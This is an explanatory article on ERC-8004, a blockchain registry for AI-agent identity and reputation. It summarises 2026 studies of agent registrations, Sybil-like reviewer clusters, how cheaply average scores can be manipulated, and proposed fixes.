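De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis published the first draft of *ERC-8004* in August 2025. Its identity and reputation registries now run on more than twenty networks, according to *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), a guide from the blockchain company Alchemy. The developers withdrew the validation registry for rework, and it was still missing from the official version in September 2026.

### From registration to a rating

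Suppose the translation supplier registers on Base, one of these networks. Its operator sends a request from a wallet, an account controlled by a secret key, and receives a token numbered 4,205. The token can link to a file with the agent's name, a description of its work and the addresses where other agents can reach it. The operator can add this link during registration, later, or not at all.

The kitchenware firm's agent finds the entry, reads the file and asks the reputation registry for a summary. The agent must specify which reviewers to count, and the registry returns the average of their ratings. If the agent doesn't know any reviewers, it can request a list of everyone who has rated the supplier and include them all. It then negotiates with the supplier over A2A and pays through x402.

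After delivery, the firm's agent submits a number, such as 87, and can add up to two tags to indicate what it measures. It can also link to a file with a comment or a payment receipt. The registry accepts ratings from any wallet except those of the supplier's owner and authorised operators. Anyone can attach a reply. The firm can withdraw its rating later, but the rating stays visible.

Earlier drafts required the supplier to authorise each reviewer. A participant in *ERC-8004*, the standard's public discussion thread, argued that this didn't prevent Sybil attacks and only discouraged feedback. The version now running doesn't require authorisation. Authorisation would have made it harder for strangers to slander a supplier, but the supplier could still have authorised its own proxies.

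The standard leaves others to decide what a good score is, which reviewers to trust and whether an advertised service works. Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, an earlier version of the specification, warns that false identities can inflate ratings and predicts that other developers will build systems to assess the reviewers. Some services already filter the ratings. For example, Quicknode's online explorer (2026) calculates scores only from ratings between 0 and 100 that carry certain tags.

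### Who had registered by May 2026

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every identity and feedback entry on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base up to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents and 155,300 feedback records.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with no link to a file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
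| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |

Xiong and colleagues checked only that the files listed services, not that the services worked, although the abstract calls them "live". But they may also have excluded some working agents, because they counted a file as valid only if it contained the exact identifier that the standard specifies.

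Many registrations came in bulk. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 15,607 agents, nearly half the total. Across the three networks, 49,187 agents had the same description of a trading agent, and almost all were on BSC. But a large owner isn't always one operator running thousands of agents. An account associated with a platform called Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses.

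Agents could receive ratings even if they had no description. At the end of the study, 11,800 of the rated agents on Base (41%) had no link to a file describing them, so a buyer couldn't learn from the registry what these agents did or how to contact them.

### Four conditions for a trustworthy score

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that a score must meet before a buyer can rely on it. They applied these conditions mainly to a plain average of all ratings, although the specification includes a warning against using one. They argue that the specification's suggested remedies, such as selecting reviewers or tags, don't yet solve the problems.

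An average is meaningful only if all the ratings measure the same thing on the same scale. In ERC-8004, a rating can be a quality score, a response time or an agent's revenue. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* shows a response time of 560 milliseconds recorded as 560, so a slower agent gets a higher number. Averaging only the ratings that share a tag doesn't always help, because reviewers use the same tag in different ways. The 19 Ethereum ratings tagged "review" mix scores out of five with scores out of 100. A supplier with five out of five from one buyer and 90 out of 100 from another would average 47.5.

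A few dishonest reviewers should also be unable to move the score as they please. The registry accepts values as large as 10³⁸, positive or negative. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, one reviewer can change the average to any target t by submitting

(n + 1)t − nm.

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero.

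Capping ratings at 100 prevents this attack, but an attacker can still submit several perfect ratings. The number needed to reach t is

n(t − m) / (100 − t),

rounded up. A supplier with four ratings averaging 85 would need two perfect ones to reach 90. Among ratings that seemed to use a 100-point scale, the median agent needed only one, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer, depending on the network.

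The third condition is that feedback must come from a real interaction. On each network, at least 98.7% of records included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. One record, Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026), gives an agent 100 for "privacy". Its comment, "Audited implementations of ERC-8004 lead to higher confidence in deployments", praises the standard and doesn't describe the agent's work.

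Xiong and colleagues also checked whether reviewers on Base had ever made the kind of payment that x402 uses, in the digital dollar USDC. They found no such payment for 93.8% of reviewers, who had written 94.9% of the feedback. Most feedback therefore lacks evidence of a purchase, but these reviewers may still have used the agent by paying another way, using a second wallet or trying a free service.

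Finally, manipulating a score should cost more than the manipulator can gain. The median cost of submitting a rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BSC and 0.27 cents on Base. Among agents on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace, median income was $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a rating there. Most of these agents handled very little money, and their income isn't the same as an attacker's profit. Still, a rating this cheap would hardly discourage anyone from faking a record to win a $300 order.

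An agent's reputation also didn't carry over from one network to another. Among 159 agents with ratings on both BSC and Base, average scores had almost no correlation (0.05). Nearly all the BSC scores were between 90 and 100, though, so they were of little use for telling agents apart.

### Reviewers with the same source of money

An owner can get around the ban on rating its own agent by opening another wallet. Xiong and colleagues looked for signs of this by tracing where each reviewer's wallet first got currency to pay fees. If wallet A first funded B, and B first funded C, they placed B and C in one group. They flagged reviewers who shared a source of funds, even if that source had funded them on different networks.

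| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as likely Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with any flagged feedback | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Some groups of reviewers are unlikely to be independent customers. On BSC, 20 reviewers whose funds traced back to one source wrote 21,863 records about 312 agents, or about 74% of all feedback on the chain. The conclusion that a few related wallets dominated the ratings there would therefore hold even if most of the other flags were wrong.

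On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a program. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets made no further transactions. The main count excludes programs as sources of funds, so it probably missed this group.

Shared funding can also link wallets that belong to strangers. If two people buy their first currency from the same exchange, the exchange may send it to both from one account. A company that funds its customers' wallets could cause the same error. Xiong and colleagues exclude programs but don't describe excluding exchange accounts, and they report no test of the method on wallets whose owners are known.

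The Ethereum results give some reason to suspect such errors. Flagged reviewers there wrote about three records each, compared with about 11 for the others. If the flagged wallets mostly belonged to operators producing reviews in bulk, they would probably have written more than the others, as flagged reviewers did on BSC (about 630 records each, compared with about 35).

On Base, 770 records included a claimed proof of payment, and 92.6% of them came from flagged reviewers, the same percentage as for records without proof. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a claimed receipt is little evidence that feedback is genuine, because nobody checks it. But 669 of the records contained a payment code that led to a real transaction, so at least about 600 flagged records refer to a real payment. Those reviewers may have bought from their own agents or cited other people's payments, or they may have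 been honest customers who shared a source of funds. The money went into a shared account that holds payments until a job is done, so the public record doesn't reliably show which agent earned it.

Even correctly identified groups may not have been trying to cheat. A monitoring company might use several wallets to rate thousands of agents automatically. Among agents that still had some feedback after the flagged ratings were removed, those ratings had raised the median Ethereum agent's score by 11 points but lowered the median BSC agent's by 9.1. Lower scores could come from attacks on rivals or from an automated reviewer with stricter standards. Whatever the motive, a buyer that counts 20 related wallets as 20 independent opinions will be too confident in the result.

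### Do agents rate one another?

Two other studies of Ethereum also found many registrations and little visible activity. *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (Mafrur and Khusumanegara, 2026) looked for signs that registered agents were ready for use, including descriptions, services, feedback and registrations on other networks. These signs were limited and mostly came from the same small group of agents. A few wallets also accounted for much of the ownership and feedback.

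OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* looked for registered agents that rated each other. In data up to 9 June 2026, about 95% of the agents on Ethereum had never received a rating, and ratings between agents were rare. Most feedback came from ordinary accounts that weren't identified as agents.

Software can use an ordinary account as easily as a person can, so some of those reviewers may have been agents. The earlier specification recommends that an agent submit feedback from the wallet listed in its registration but doesn't require it, so an agent that uses another wallet will look like an outside reviewer.

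Another participant replied to OB-David that agents may work together and judge each other without recording it on the blockchain, in which case the public ratings would show only part of a larger trust network. OB-David agreed that this was a serious limitation, particularly on Ethereum, where fees are high, and pointed to the much larger amount of feedback on Base. But Xiong and colleagues attribute over 90% of that feedback to flagged reviewers, so its volume is weak evidence of a trust network.

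Payment data further support the objection. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin and Chen, 2026) analysed 11.64 million x402 payments and 386,665 ERC-8004 identities. Many payments evidently take place without a rating, although not every x402 payment involves a registered agent. An agent with an empty ERC-8004 record may therefore have done work that a buyer can't learn about from the registry.

### Proposed changes and partial fixes

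Xiong and colleagues recommend six changes:

| Change | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Separate active agents from reserved names | One standard test, with inactive entries hidden from searches |
| Define the tags | A fixed unit and range for each tag, and one tag for overall quality |
| Use a more robust average | A median or trimmed average, with a limit on each reviewer's influence |
| Require evidence of an interaction | A link to a payment or confirmed task, or at least a label for ratings without one |
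| Make influence cost more | A deposit that false reviewers can lose, or weights based on payments |
| Provide a default Sybil filter | A shared limit for reviewers with the same source of funds or verified identity |

A limit on each reviewer would deal with cases like the one on Base where a single reviewer rated the same agent 1,181 times. Checking payments would stop invented receipts but not purchases by a supplier's own proxies. Like the study's detection method, the Sybil filter could mistake an exchange's customers for one reviewer and miss a cheat who funds each wallet separately. Xiong and colleagues didn't build or test these changes.

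Other developers have adopted parts of these ideas. The Nuwa project limits feedback values to between 0 and 100 in its own version of the registry, and Helixa calculates its own score for agents on Base instead of using the plain average. These fixes help only people who use those services. In later posts in *ERC-8004*, developers propose deposits that an agent would lose for bad work, and one team has put such a system on a test network.

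Xiong and colleagues reported their findings to the standard's developers, but the official version doesn't seem to have changed much since. When Singh described the standard in September 2026, it still let any address rate any agent, made payment receipts optional and left scoring to others. Singh advises buyers to count only ratings that come from known reviewers or include proof of payment, and warns that the standard is a draft and may change.

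A proposed internet standard, *Attested Agent Payment Authorization* (2026), would require an agent to prove that it is running approved code before it can authorise a payment. This evidence is available from the first transaction and would show whether the software behind a trusted name had changed, but not whether the agent does good work.

### Open registries and closed marketplaces

ERC-8004 made feedback public before there was a reliable way to assess reviewers. During its first three and a half months, that openness allowed ratings that cost little to post, and were often related, to outnumber those with any evidence of a purchase. A buyer can filter these ratings out but may have little feedback left. On Base, counting only reviewers with a history of USDC payments would remove about 95% of the feedback, and some of the remaining reviewers may have paid a different agent from the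 one they rated.

Xiong and colleagues didn't measure whether manipulated scores caused anyone to lose money. It is also unclear how many purchasing agents use the scores, so the study can't show whether access to the registry makes their choices better or worse.

A closed marketplace could avoid several of these problems because its operator controls who can take part. The operator could verify sellers' identities, use one rating scale and accept ratings only after a purchase on the platform. The ERC-8004 results don't show how well those controls work, and the operator might have reasons to hide bad ratings.

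Outsiders could study ERC-8004 because they could trace every rating to a wallet and often trace the wallet's money. Anthropic published its own results from Project Deal, but a commercial marketplace might not release its records. To compare fraud in open and closed systems, researchers would need the closed marketplace's records of payments, disputes and deleted reviews, as well as the scores it shows buyers.
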